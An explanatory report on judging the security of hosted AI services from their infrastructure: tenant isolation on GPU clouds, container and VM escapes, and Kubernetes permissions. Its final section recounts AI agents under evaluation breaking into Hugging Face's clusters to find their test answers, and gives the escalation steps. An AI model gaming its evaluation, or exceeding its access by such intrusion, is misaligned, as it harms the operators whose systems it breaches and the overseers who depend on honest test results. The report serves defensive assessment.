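# Assessing the Security of Hosted AI Services from Their Infrastructure and Configuration

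## What a hosted AI service consists of and who can see which part

A hosted AI service runs a machine-learning model on computers that a provider controls, and sells access to it over the internet. Customers send text and receive text back. Many providers also sell fine-tuning, in which the provider trains an adjusted version of the model on example data the customer supplies. Either way, customers hand over material they would not publish, and most cannot inspect the machines that receive it. Outside researchers assessing such a service's security therefore work from partial evidence: how the service responds, what the provider has published, and sometimes what the provider lets them inspect.

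The running example is an invented company, Tarn. Tarn has taken an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and serves it through an API, an interface that other programs call. It owns no AI chips (GPUs) and rents them from a GPU cloud, a company that rents out GPUs and is often called a neocloud. Tarn's customers, or tenants, share its hardware and software, and can chat with the model or fine-tune it. This setup is not unusual. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) describes a working stack for serving models on eight leased virtual machines with one GPU each. At a larger scale, *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a legal-research model fine-tuned from the open-weight Qwen family, describes a serving platform of eleven clusters in four geographies.

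### One chat request

A customer's program sends Tarn a prompt and an API key, a secret string that identifies the account. The request first reaches the gateway, a program that checks credentials and routes requests to the models. *Beyond Pre-Training* (Conciatore, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway in use at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, the open-source LiteLLM, which also enforces budgets and rate limits and restricts each user to certain models. If the encrypted connection ends at the gateway, as it usually does, the gateway handles every prompt in readable form, even if it runs no model itself. A gateway can also put several versions of a model behind one address, as *Evaluating Kubernetes Performance for GenAI Inference* (2026) describes, so a customer who calls the same address on two days cannot infer that the same model answered both times.

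Like nearly everything at Tarn, the gateway runs in a container, which is a packaged program with its own file system and its own share of processor and memory. The other common way to divide a computer is the virtual machine, a simulated computer that a program called a hypervisor isolates from others on the same machine. According to Kubernetes' *Overview*, each virtual machine has its own operating system, while containers on the same host share one, which makes them lighter but less strictly separated. Tarn uses both: it rents virtual machines from the GPU cloud and runs containers inside them.

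A container starts from an image, a bundle of files that holds the program and the libraries it needs. Engineers can refer to an image by a tag, a label such as a version number, or by a digest, a fingerprint computed from its contents. A digest identifies an image exactly, but someone can reassign a tag to a different image, as *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) points out when listing its own software. The difference matters more to someone judging a service from documents than to engineers. A reader knows only roughly which program Tarn means if it publishes a tag, but can use a digest to fetch the image, if it is public, and examine its files. The digest doesn't show whether Tarn runs that image.

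Kubernetes, an open-source system, places these containers on machines and restarts the ones that fail. The group of machines is called a cluster, and each machine is a node. The smallest unit that Kubernetes places on a node is a pod, which holds one or more containers. In a survey by CNCF (2026), the foundation behind Kubernetes, 66% of organizations that host generative AI models used Kubernetes for some or all of the work of answering requests. CNCF has an interest in reporting high usage, but technical reports from individual operators are reasonably consistent with its figure. Engineers declare a desired state, such as four copies of the gateway, and Kubernetes's control processes continually adjust the cluster to match it. An admission policy is a rule that rejects an unsafe workload before the cluster starts it.

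The gateway passes the prompt to the inference server, the program that loads a model and answers requests with it. Tarn uses vLLM, an open-source server that the Swiss centre and the *Thomson* platform also run. At startup, vLLM reads the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, from storage into GPU memory. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup on the British supercomputer Isambard-AI in which each pod read the downloaded weights from an attached storage volume.

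The server then splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and batches it with requests from other customers. The GPU processes the whole prompt in one pass, then produces the answer one token at a time. To avoid repeating earlier work for every new token, the server keeps intermediate results in GPU memory, in the key-value cache. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cloud providers serve language models, reports that this cache can fill tens of gigabytes per session in long conversations, and that sharing it between customers could leak one customer's prompt to another.

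When a model is too large for one machine, the parts of vLLM exchange data, including cache contents, over the network. vLLM's *Security* guide warns that all such traffic is insecure by default and needs an isolated network. Whoever installs vLLM has to provide that network, so an assessor who knows that Tarn runs vLLM, even a fully patched version, still doesn't know whether Tarn has done so.

The answer travels back through the gateway, which counts tokens for billing and may log the exchange. By then the customer's text has been in the memory of both the gateway and the GPU, and it may also have crossed an internal network and been written to disk.

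### One fine-tuning job

The same customer now wants a model that writes in the house style of a law firm. On Tarn's website, the customer picks the base model, uploads a file of examples and presses a button. The large cloud companies already sell fine-tuning as a managed service, and Conciatore and colleagues are exploring this "one-click" arrangement for users without the expertise to run the training themselves. Tarn's customer supplies data and a few settings, but never code. This restriction matters because users who can deploy their own software, as in the sandboxes the Swiss centre also offers, start from inside the cluster, while Tarn's customer has only a web form and an API.

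The button starts a fine-tuning pipeline, the chain of steps that turns the customer's data into an adjusted model ready to serve. Tarn stores the upload, and a processing program checks it and converts it into the format that training requires. The remaining steps follow the design in *MinT* (2026), in which the developer Mind Lab describes a system for training and serving many variants of one model. The service puts the job in a queue and gives the customer a number for checking its progress. When a suitable machine is free, a training program that already holds the base model in memory starts training on the customer's data. It writes the result to shared storage, and an inference server loads it when the first request for it arrives.

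Fine-tuning usually produces an adapter, not a whole new model. The common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps the original weights frozen. For a table of weights W with d rows and d columns, training learns two thin tables, B (d × r) and A (r × d), where the rank r is a small number, and the server computes with W + BA. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, the frozen table has about 16.8 million entries and the two thin ones have 131,072 in total, or 0.8%. *ALTO* (2026), a paper on scheduling many such training jobs, reports that adapters usually add fewer than 1% extra parameters. The share rises with the rank. A rank-32 adapter that Mind Lab measured took 252 MiB, about 3% of the 8.06 GB for the full four-billion-parameter model.

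Small adapters make it affordable to serve hundreds of customers from one base model. They are also a more attractive target for thieves than Tarn's base weights, which are already public. The law firm's adapter is private, may contain traces of the firm's documents, and could be copied over a gigabit connection in a couple of seconds. In *MinT*, a customer's model name points to a record, which points to a particular adapter file. That record is another weak point, because anyone able to edit it at Tarn could make the firm's model name return another model's answers without changing any weights.

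The training program has to read the upload, write the adapter and make some requests to Kubernetes. To make those requests, it needs an identity, which in a cluster is a service account. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* defines this as a non-human account belonging to one namespace, a named subdivision of the cluster. Every namespace comes with a default account that can do almost nothing. Engineers add permissions by writing a role and binding it to the account. Kubernetes places an account's credentials inside every pod that runs under that account, whether or not the program uses them, unless engineers turn this off. An intruder who takes over a pod can then use its account's permissions. Tarn gives its gateway, inference servers and fine-tuning programs a namespace and a service account each.

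Tarn's engineers set all this up with infrastructure as code, which means they write files declaring which machines, networks and permissions should exist, and tools create them from the files. At the Swiss centre, each cluster has a folder of such files, which set details including the number of nodes, their memory and disks, their network, and the groups of people who own the cluster. A second tool then compares the declared software configuration with what is running in production and corrects any differences. An outsider can read the files without touching the live system, but they are reliable evidence only if they still match it. They may also cover only part of the service. The Swiss centre takes fine-tuning requests through Kubernetes but runs the training under Slurm, a separate scheduler for supercomputers, so an inspector who read only the Kubernetes files would miss the machines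 that train on customers' data.

### What there is to protect

Tarn has four things to protect: its customers' prompts and data, the weights (above all the private adapters), the correctness of the answers, and the availability of the service. Security engineers group these under confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a flaw can break one while the others hold. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026), an entry for vLLM in a public database of software flaws, is scored as such a case. (Such entries often correspond to a CVE, an entry in the main public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.) The flaw concerns a network connection that vLLM opened too widely when running across several machines. It scores 7.5 out of 10, with a high impact on availability and none on confidentiality or integrity. But the entry's title refers to data exposure, so whoever scored it presumably thought the exposed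 data worthless to an attacker, a judgement that the 7.5 alone does not show.

A service can also stay available while its confidentiality or integrity fails. A thief can copy the law firm's adapter without interrupting the service or changing any answers. Swapping the adapter corrupts the answers, but the status page still shows the service running normally. Reliability figures therefore reveal little about confidentiality or integrity. *Thomson* reports a success rate above 99.9% for its serving platform, which is good evidence of availability but doesn't show who can read the prompts.

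From here on, this report considers only the infrastructure, not how the model behaves when users try to trick it. *Thomson* reports that its model passed 90% of 11,167 safety test prompts without step-by-step reasoning and 93% with it. Some of these prompts tried to talk the model out of its rules. The results would have been the same on a laptop or on a cluster with no passwords, so they are not evidence that the infrastructure is secure. Noor and colleagues criticise earlier surveys for studying hostile prompts separately from the systems that serve the model. This criticism is reasonable for engineering, because safety filters and serving share the same limited response time, but the two kinds of evidence still need to be weighed separately. Tarn's model has no tools for acting on other systems, so the worst a hostile prompt can do is make it produce bad text. If a malformed request crashes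 the inference server, that is an infrastructure flaw, even though the request arrives by the same route as a prompt.

### Four vantage points

How much an observer can learn about Tarn depends on their access. A stranger with no account can find the gateway's public address, inspect its encryption certificate and send a request, which the gateway refuses. A stranger should learn nothing more, but mistakes can expose more of the service. Microsoft found that the standard Kubernetes installation of Mage AI, a platform for building data and AI pipelines, exposed its control page to the internet without requiring a login. The page ran under a service account with roughly an administrator's powers over the cluster, and attackers exploited this. Mage AI has since turned authentication on by default.

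A paying customer has an access key and can see only answers, response times, error messages and the progress of their own jobs. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes an Austrian cluster where researchers from partner institutions call the models with a key of limited scope and need no account on the cluster. This is good practice, but it also means that a customer may pay for years of use without learning anything about the cluster's permissions.

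An invited tester or auditor has access to what their agreement with the provider covers, which may include configuration files, the live cluster and the people who run it.

Reading published material requires no consent and sometimes reveals more about a service's internals than a customer can see. Watson and colleagues give the exact version of vLLM they used, along with sample deployment files, and part of their infrastructure code is public. They also acknowledge a weakness that no customer could have noticed. Programs that need the machine's fast network run in a namespace where Kubernetes' usual restrictions on containers do not apply. Operators differ in how much they choose to publish. The Swiss centre has published its architecture in detail but keeps model files and deployment settings in a repository that only the administrators of its inference service can open.

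The table shows what each observer can see of Tarn, assuming Tarn has exposed nothing by mistake and has published a general description of its service but no code.

| Layer | Stranger | Paying customer | Invited tester or auditor | Reader of published material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Address, certificate, refusals | Responses, limits, error messages | Settings and logs | API documentation |
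| Inference server | Nothing | Answers and their timing | Version, settings, network rules | The program's name, if Tarn gives it |
| Container images | Nothing | Nothing | Contents and digests | Public images that Tarn names |
| Service accounts and roles | Nothing | Nothing | Declared and live permissions | General statements |
| Infrastructure code | Nothing | Nothing | The files and their history | Nothing |
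| Fine-tuning pipeline | Nothing | Own uploads, job status, finished model | Each step and its access to storage | General description |
| Base weights | The developer's public copy | The developer's public copy | The copy that Tarn loads | The developer's public copy |
| Adapters | Nothing | Own adapter, through its answers | Stored files and access rules | Nothing |
| GPU cloud's hosts | Nothing | Nothing | Usually nothing | The GPU cloud's own documents |

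One person can hold several of these positions, and a careful researcher will usually read the documentation and buy an account before asking for an invitation. Even an invited researcher cannot inspect the GPU cloud's hosts. Tarn can give an auditor access to its own virtual machines, but the hypervisor beneath them belongs to another company, and Tarn has no access to it.

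## Isolation between customers on shared hardware

Tenant isolation holds between two customers of a service when neither can use the access they bought to read the other's data, change the other's data or results, or stop the other's work. It must hold even against deliberate attacks, so the more a provider lets customers run, the harder isolation is to keep. Tarn's customers can only send text and upload training files, but a customer of Tarn's GPU cloud may have full administrator rights (root) on a whole machine and can run any program there.

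Tarn needs to be isolated from the GPU cloud's other tenants, and Tarn's own customers need to be isolated from one another. An isolation failure at the GPU cloud could expose all of Tarn's customers at once, however carefully Tarn had set up its own software.

Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the key, which protects prompts on their way to Tarn and data on stolen disks. But the inference server must have the prompt in readable form to answer it, and during that time only isolation keeps other customers on the same hardware from reading it. A provider's claim that it encrypts all data in transit and in storage can therefore be true even if its customers can read each other's memory.

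Access control determines which identity may make which request. It is one way to isolate tenants, and several of the failures below are ordinary access-control mistakes. Isolation also has to hold when every request is authorized. In one case below, Cloudflare customers could read remnants of other customers' files through permitted reads of their own disks.

### Containers, virtual machines and dedicated machines

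Containers on the same machine share the operating system's kernel, which controls memory, disks and network connections. Linux separates containers mainly with two kernel features, namespaces and resource limits. Namespaces give each container its own view of files, processes and network connections, so that a program inside cannot address those outside. (Kubernetes namespaces are a different feature, used to subdivide a cluster.) Resource limits cap the processor time and memory a container can use, which protects the availability of other containers but not the confidentiality of their data.

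Both features depend on the kernel working correctly. *Dirty Frag*, a post by a company that runs untrusted code, describes what happens when it doesn't. The Dirty Frag flaw let a program overwrite the copy of any file that Linux holds in memory, and Linux keeps these copies for the whole machine, not for each container. An attacker with such a flaw doesn't need to break the namespaces, because the attack happens in the kernel beneath them.

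An attacker who takes over a virtual machine's kernel controls only that virtual machine. To reach another one on the same host, the attacker must also break the hypervisor or some other part of the host. This is harder than taking over a kernel because a virtual machine needs only a few services from its host, mostly processor time, memory, and the movement of network packets and disk blocks. An ordinary program can make hundreds of different requests to a kernel, and a mistake in handling any of them may let an attacker take over the kernel.

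When a customer rents a dedicated machine, no other customer uses it at the same time. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), an investigation by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the leading AI labs rent whole clusters this way and generally limit the operator to read-only access. A dedicated machine still usually shares a network, storage servers and a monitoring system with other customers' machines. It is also connected to a management network, through which the provider restarts and reinstalls it. Other customers will have used the machine before, and others will use it later.

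A customer who tampers with a machine's network card could affect later customers. Many GPU clouds use NVIDIA's BlueField cards, which have their own processor, memory and operating system. Providers often use them to keep customers' networks separate. By default, the card trusts the administrator of the machine it is plugged into, and on a rented dedicated machine that administrator is the customer. The customer could then alter the software that enforces the separation. Reinstalling the machine's software doesn't reinstall the card's, so the alteration could still be there for the next customer. Nanos and colleagues checked only a handful of providers and found the path from machine to card open on at least one host. They do not report having used it. NVIDIA offers a "zero-trust" mode that closes the path, and Nanos and colleagues advise providers to also reinstall the card's software between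 customers.

### How a GPU weakens a container

A container that uses a GPU needs access to the device and to driver software that matches the host's. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs on the host, provides this access through hooks, which are programs that the host runs at fixed points in a container's life. Before each GPU container starts, some of these hooks run with root privileges on the host and handle material that the container's author wrote.

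Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in one of these hooks. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, reported it to NVIDIA in May 2025, and NVIDIA published it that July as CVE-2025-23266, with a severity of 9.0 out of 10. The hook inherited environment variables from the container's image. A program reads these named settings when it starts, and some of them determine which additional code it loads. The hook also started with the container's file system as its working directory, so whoever built the image controlled both the settings and the files that the hook would find. An attacker could build an image that made the hook load the attacker's code and run it as root on the host. The namespaces and resource limits worked as intended but didn't stop the attack, because the hook ran the code outside them.

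NVIDIA's fix, in version 1.17.8, stops settings that the container controls from reaching the hook. Operators who could not upgrade could disable the hook instead. Before calling a machine with an older version of the toolkit vulnerable, an assessor should check whether the hook is enabled and, for versions before 1.17.5, whether the toolkit runs in the one mode that had the flaw.

The flaw's score of 9.0 is the same for every service, but the danger to each service depended on who could supply its images. Wiz points out that an affected machine need not be reachable from the internet, and considers the danger greatest where customers run their own containers on shared GPU machines. Tarn's customers supply no images, so they could not have attacked each other this way. However, if Tarn rented containers on shared machines rather than renting virtual machines, any other customer of the GPU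 cloud could have attacked Tarn.

Wiz concludes that containers should never be the only barrier between tenants. It says providers should assume a flaw exists and add a stronger barrier, such as virtualization. Wiz sells security products, but its other findings support this advice. It had disclosed a similar escape in the same toolkit a year earlier, and had used escapes of this kind to reach customers' data at the hosting companies Replicate and DigitalOcean.

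### What SemiAnalysis found at 25 GPU clouds

SemiAnalysis rates GPU clouds in its ClusterMAX ranking, with levels such as Gold and Bronze. Between April and July 2026, its testers examined 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth. They worked mainly from a customer's position and interviewed providers and their customers about what the testers could not see themselves. They used a program to compare the installed software with the oldest versions still listed as safe in vendors' security notices. They also checked how providers had configured networks, storage and monitoring. The testers looked only for publicly known weaknesses, some of them more than three years old, so a cluster that passed could still have had unpublished flaws.

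Nanos and colleagues also call a design bad if a single mistake, such as one unpatched flaw or one wrong setting, immediately exposes one tenant to another. This criterion is useful well beyond their study. By this standard, a design that separates tenants only with containers is bad even when the containers are fully patched. They also consider virtual machines on shared hardware a bad design, though a less risky one.

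**Outdated software.** One provider with a Bronze rating failed all four version checks shown in the article, which covered NVIDIA's CUDA software, the container programs runc and Docker, and network-card firmware. Its Docker version was in the range affected by a flaw that could let a malicious container run code as root on the host. Microsoft's Azure, rated Gold, passed the same four checks, but its NVIDIA driver was too old in the two environments the testers examined. Only a handful of providers monitored security notices automatically. Most of the others patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer.

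The NVIDIA toolkit flaw was still exploitable at several providers about a year after the fix. The testers used it to gain root on the virtual machine hosting their container, and went no further. Nanos and colleagues present this as an example of layered security working. The virtual machine limited what this attack alone could reach, but the testers never tried to break out of it, so the result does not show how strong its isolation was.

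The control plane is the group of programs that runs a Kubernetes cluster, keeping its records and deciding where pods go. One provider used vCluster, an open-source tool that gives each tenant what looks like a separate cluster. Its tenants shared both the underlying control plane and the machines, against the advice in vCluster's documentation. The testers could see the names of other tenants' namespaces and details of the physical machines. They also found that the cluster's software was more than two years out of date and that its rules for blocking traffic between tenants did not work properly. The kubelet, the program that manages pods on each machine, had a public internet address.

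Together, these faults offered three possible ways to obtain other tenants' credentials and run code in their part of the system. The testers built one of these attacks in an afternoon and used it to run code in a second tenant account that the provider had created for them, so they didn't touch another customer's data. This is the most serious result in the article, because someone who can run code as another tenant can usually read and change whatever that tenant's programs can.

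One of the other tenants on this infrastructure was a well-known company that sold answers from open-weight models to the public, much as Tarn does. Nanos and colleagues argue that any tenant could have read the prompts of that company's customers and might have been able to alter the answers. This is plausible because the attack worked between two accounts on the same infrastructure, but the detailed description includes no attack on the company itself. Elsewhere, the article reports that the testers read data across tenants on public inference services, but does not identify whose data it was.

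**An over-privileged monitoring key.** Another provider gave the testers a dashboard that showed their own four machines and, by mistake, one belonging to somebody else. After reporting this, they found that the dashboard fetched its data from a central database with a key that could read every tenant's logs and measurements. Only the display limited what each tenant saw. By querying the database directly, the testers could see information about banks, telecommunications companies, research institutions and a national intelligence agency, including project names, GPU use, and the request counts and response times of vLLM servers. The reported data included no prompts or model weights. A key restricted to one tenant's data would have prevented the exposure even with the faulty display.

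**Faulty network partition keys.** Many GPU clusters connect their machines with InfiniBand, a fast network that uses partition keys to determine which machines can see one another. One provider had created a new partition but left the default one active. A query there returned 532 names and endpoints, some of which identified other customers, and the testers went no further. At another provider, the testers' machines belonged to a correctly isolated partition but also to the default partition, which contained every machine on the network. The testers could find 80 machines, but a basic connection test between their own four failed. The article does not report that they read anything from other customers' machines at either provider.

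These findings are good evidence that basic isolation failures occur at commercial GPU clouds, but much weaker evidence of how often they occur. The article has "most" in its title, but it doesn't report how many providers failed each check, or how many had any failure that exposed one tenant to another. Several of the stories could be about the same provider. The article also doesn't name the providers that had isolation failures, so Tarn could not use it to find out whether its own GPU cloud was among them.

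The clusters may not have been typical either. Providers supplied them knowing that SemiAnalysis would rate them, so they could have been better maintained than usual. Haste could also have made them worse, since the provider with the 80 visible machines attributed a missing security key to the rush to deliver the cluster. SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells research on the industry and the article promotes its testing program and the next edition of its ranking. This is a reason to discount the title more than the individual findings, which describe specific faults that providers then corrected.

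### Two failures in stronger designs

In September 2026, Cloudflare (2026) disclosed a flaw in Containers, a service that runs customers' programs on servers shared by many accounts. The flaw also affected Cloudflare Sandboxes, which the company sells as a safe place to run untrusted code. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Fixes Flaw That Let One Container Read Another Customer's Leftover Disk* (2026) gives the details. The system assembled each container's disk from 64-kilobyte blocks in a common pool. When a customer deleted a container, its blocks went back to the pool. Linux normally wipes such a block before reusing it, but Cloudflare's pool had a setting that skipped this step. If the next container wrote only four kilobytes to a block, the other 60 still held the previous owner's data.

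Researchers at the security firm Accomplish found leftover data in 18 of 24 attempts on the live service, and on 20 of 22 underlying machines across four continents. They said it included databases, browser profiles and credential files. An attacker could not choose whose data turned up, and the researchers did not show that anyone could alter a running customer's data. Encrypting each container's disk with its own key, and destroying that key along with the container, would have made the leftover data unreadable. Encrypting the whole pool with one key would not have helped, because the server would have decrypted the blocks for whichever container held them.

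Correcting the setting ensured that newly assigned blocks were clean, but running containers and the servers' caches still held old ones, so Cloudflare also had to replace every running disk and clear the caches. It finished on September 19, fifteen days after the researchers' report. Cloudflare searched its records of disk activity and found no sign that anyone else had used the method. However, The Hacker News notes that the company did not say how far back those records went or when the unsafe setting was introduced, so the length of the exposure is unknown.

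The other failure came to light through a contest in August 2026, in which the hosting company Vercel offered prizes totalling $1 million for breaking out of its sandboxes. Flaws found only by reading code did not qualify for a reward. Each sandbox ran in its own small virtual machine with its own kernel. Yibelo's *PwnEscape* recounts that within three days the security firm pwn.ai had found a way to make the host disclose some of its memory. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much of the analysis under human direction.

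The flaw, CVE-2026-99999, was in the part of the host's Linux kernel that handles network packets. Linux can postpone calculating a packet's checksum, a number that helps the receiver detect damage. The packet then carries the position where the checksum belongs. The host checked the packet's header and later wrote the checksum at that position without making sure it was outside the header. A virtual machine could therefore cause a change to a header that the host had already approved. The fix adds the missing check. The host was exposed because it had to process its guests' packets, even though the hypervisor worked correctly.

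The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that pwn.ai showed that an attacker could read host memory on Vercel's live service. Each packet could return about 32 bytes, and the sender could repeat this indefinitely. Vercel said nobody in the contest had demonstrated reading a customer's files or secrets. The researcher crashed a host and took control of it only in a laboratory, on his own machines, which he had set up to resemble Vercel's. The kernel's maintainers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10. An attacker must already be running code in a virtual machine on the host, which a GPU cloud's customers do but Tarn's customers do not.

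Other providers rely on the same kernel code, and a fix to the source protects nobody until operators install it. According to AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026), versions 8, 9 and 10 of that Linux distribution were affected, and on October 16 the patched kernels were available only for testing.

Cloudflare's mistake was a single storage setting, and an auditor who knew to look for it could have found it. Yibelo found no misconfiguration at Vercel and considered its sandbox hardened beyond industry standards. A thorough review of Vercel's settings would have missed the problem, because the flaw was in software that nearly everyone trusted. For flaws like this one, an assessor learns more from how quickly a provider patches its hosts than from its configuration.

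### Where the boundary runs in mixed arrangements

Many services run containers inside virtual machines. When each container has a virtual machine to itself, an assessor comparing services should count the virtual machine as the barrier between tenants and the container as a convenience that may slow an attacker down. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* quotes Vercel's description of such a design, in which a Linux container runs the customer's code inside a small virtual machine with a dedicated kernel. If the code escapes from the container, it gains control of a virtual machine with no other customer in it. Tenant isolation still holds at that point, but it could fail if the provider left a credential there that opens other parts of the system, or if the attacker then breaks out of the virtual machine.

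Tarn also runs containers inside virtual machines, but these virtual machines separate Tarn only from the GPU cloud's other customers. One inference server handles requests from the law firm and Tarn's other customers in a single batch, so no container or virtual machine separates these customers from one another. Only the server's own tracking of which data belongs to which customer keeps their data separate.

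This bookkeeping can fail. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) reports that a configuration mismatch triggered a bug in SGLang, an open-source inference server, and exposed parts of the key-value cache (the server's stored intermediate results) across requests. Stronger virtual machines would not have prevented this, because the same program was handling all the requests. Tarn could give the law firm its own inference server on its own GPU, but it would lose much of the saving from serving hundreds of small adapters with one base model.

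Conversely, isolation can fail on dedicated servers if customers share a dashboard. Suppose a GPU cloud gives every customer separate machines and a correctly partitioned network, but collects everyone's measurements in one database, with one key that can read them all. No customer can run code on another's machines or read their memory, but one customer can read data about another's work, so isolation has failed by the definition at the start of this section. The harm depends on what the database holds. Request counts may reveal how a competitor's business is doing, and project names may reveal what it is working on. Logs can be far more harmful if a program writes prompts or passwords to them.

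Asking about isolation separately for each thing that customers might share is therefore more accurate than calling a whole service isolated or not. The answer "dedicated servers" covers only processors and memory. Tarn would still need to ask its GPU cloud who else can reach the storage, the internal network, the monitoring data and the management network, and what the provider erases from disks and network cards before a machine passes from one customer to the next.

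## Cluster permissions and how far one breach can spread

Barriers between customers help less once an intruder controls one of the provider's own programs. The damage then depends mainly on what that program is allowed to do in the cluster and which credentials it can get.

### Least privilege, reach and likelihood

Least privilege is the rule that people and programs should have only the permissions their work requires. Tarn's converter, the program that prepares uploaded training files, needs to read one file and write another. Under least privilege, it can't list other customers' uploads, open their adapters or start new programs through Kubernetes.

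The reach of a breach, which security engineers often call its blast radius, is everything an intruder could read, change or stop, directly or indirectly, after taking over a given program. If Tarn's converter holds a database password, and the database contains a key to the adapter store, an intruder who takes over the converter can reach the adapters even though no rule gives the converter access to them. An assessor can draw each program and account as a point, with an arrow from A to B wherever control of A yields B's credentials. The reach is everything the intruder could do with the first program and every point they can get to from it by following arrows. Reviewing accounts one at a time tends to understate the reach, because each arrow can look harmless on its own.

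Least privilege usually limits how far a breach can spread, but some programs need extensive permissions to work. For example, a program that attaches disks to machines may need administrator rights on every machine, and an intruder who takes over the program gains those rights.

The likelihood of a first break-in is separate from how far it can spread. Suppose Tarn has 400 customers and an intruder takes over the converter once every five years on average. If the converter receives a credential only for the current job, each break-in exposes roughly one customer's upload. If it holds a key to the whole store, each break-in exposes the uploads of all 400. Better patching might turn five years into ten, but it would not reduce the number of customers exposed each time. An assessor therefore learns little about reach from a good patching record, or about the likelihood of a break-in from narrow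 permissions.

### Four controls inside a cluster

**Role permissions** determine which requests each service account may make to Kubernetes. The default account in a namespace can do almost nothing, so the danger usually comes from software that operators install later. Storage drivers, network software and monitoring tools come with their own accounts and roles, and many run a pod on every node. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that granting these pods overly broad permissions can spread powerful credentials throughout a cluster. *Kubernetes Privilege Escalation* (Avrahami, 2022) found that in half of the most popular Kubernetes platforms, an attacker who escaped one container could, by default, gain administrator control of the whole cluster. Those defaults may have changed since. A role is safest when it grants only the permissions its program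 uses. AWS's *Harden Kubernetes RBAC in Amazon EKS*, a guide to Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, advises operators to review the roles of storage drivers and other per-node programs, and to check what each account can do.

**Admission policies** restrict what kind of pod anyone may create. A pod can be configured to run as privileged, which removes most of the barriers between a container and its machine, or to mount the machine's disk. Either setting can give whoever created the pod control of the machine. Kubernetes has a built-in check with three levels. "Privileged" allows everything, "baseline" rejects pods that use well-known ways to gain access to the machine, and "restricted" adds further limits, such as not letting programs run as root. Unless the operator chooses a level, the check normally rejects nothing. AWS recommends at least baseline across the cluster and restricted wherever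 ordinary programs run.

**Network policies** determine which pods may connect to which addresses. By default, every pod can connect to every other pod and usually to the internet. The safe setting blocks every connection except those each program needs. Kubernetes relies on separate network software to enforce these policies, and some of that software ignores them, so a failed test connection is stronger evidence that traffic is blocked than a policy file is.

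The fourth control is **access to the cloud's credential service**. A machine rented from a large cloud company can query a local address, called the instance metadata service, for information about itself, including temporary credentials for the cloud account. This saves engineers from storing passwords on the machine. But many pods share one machine, and any pod that can reach the service can obtain the machine's credentials. On Amazon's managed Kubernetes, some ways of creating the machines leave the service open to pods by default. The safe configuration blocks pods from the service and gives each program that needs cloud access its own identity.

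That setting can stop programs that rely on instance metadata from working. Esri's *ArcGIS Enterprise on Kubernetes pods are unable to access instance metadata* (2025), a support page for mapping software, describes an installation in which the program that manages load balancers cannot start because it relies on the machine's credentials. An operator who sees this error can give that one program its own identity or reopen the metadata service to every pod. Reopening it is quicker, which may be one reason the unsafe setting persists.

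### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets that its users upload. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into its systems to look for the answers to their tests. Starting from a single uploaded dataset, they gained administrator rights over several of the company's clusters, without a human directing the individual steps.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27, reconstructs the events. The accompanying replay covers 17,613 recovered actions between July 9 and July 13. The agents (programs that act through a model) spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has also published a report, and the two accounts differ on several points that affect which control would have helped.

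**Code execution in a dataset worker.** Hugging Face runs programs called workers that automatically open uploaded datasets. A dataset can refer to data stored elsewhere. The worker accepted references to files on its own machine and returned the files' contents. The agents used this flaw to obtain the worker's settings, including cloud keys and a database password, before running any code. A separate flaw in how the worker read a dataset's configuration then let them run their own programs. According to OpenAI, they eventually did so on 41 production workers.

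A worker that rejected local file references and treated configuration as plain data would have stopped both attacks. *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by Delinea, which sells credential management, notes that the worker checked web addresses against a list and had blocked the agents' earlier attempts to fetch remote pages, including the metadata service. The list did not cover local files.

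Any account holder could have found these flaws, because uploading a dataset is ordinary use of the site. Wiz's researchers had already used the same kind of access to run code on Hugging Face by uploading a crafted model, and they concluded that an attacker could have gone on to reach other customers' model data. They looked at models, however, and the 2026 flaws were in dataset processing.

The agents' code obtained the node's credentials from the metadata service. Amazon's managed Kubernetes accepts these credentials as proof of the node's identity, so the agents could then connect to the cluster as that node. Blocking pods from reaching the metadata service would have stopped the attack at this step, and Delinea considers this the most effective single measure. Hugging Face has since made that change for all its workloads.

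A customer could not have seen this setting without first breaking in. An invited tester could have checked it from an ordinary pod in minutes, and an auditor could have read it in the infrastructure code if it was declared there. Neither would have needed new research, because *Privilege escalation in AWS Elastic Kubernetes Service* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2023) had already described the path from a pod to control of a cluster. In August 2026, Trinh and Nguyen added a note that the agents had followed this path exactly.

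OpenAI reports that one of its agents used the node's identity to read details of the node and its pod, but that the cluster refused requests for wider listings and for Secrets, the objects in which Kubernetes stores passwords and keys. To go further, the agents needed an account with more permissions.

Kubernetes lets a node request credentials for the pods it runs because the node has to deliver those credentials to them. The agents used this ordinary function to obtain credentials, valid for 24 hours, for the node's storage driver, whose role allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster. *Create pods cluster-wide*, an entry in RBAC Atlas' public catalogue of risky permissions, rates this permission as critical because its holder can use it to take over machines. A storage driver may need to create helper pods, but rarely in every namespace. Removing the permission or limiting it to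 one well-guarded namespace would have closed this route.

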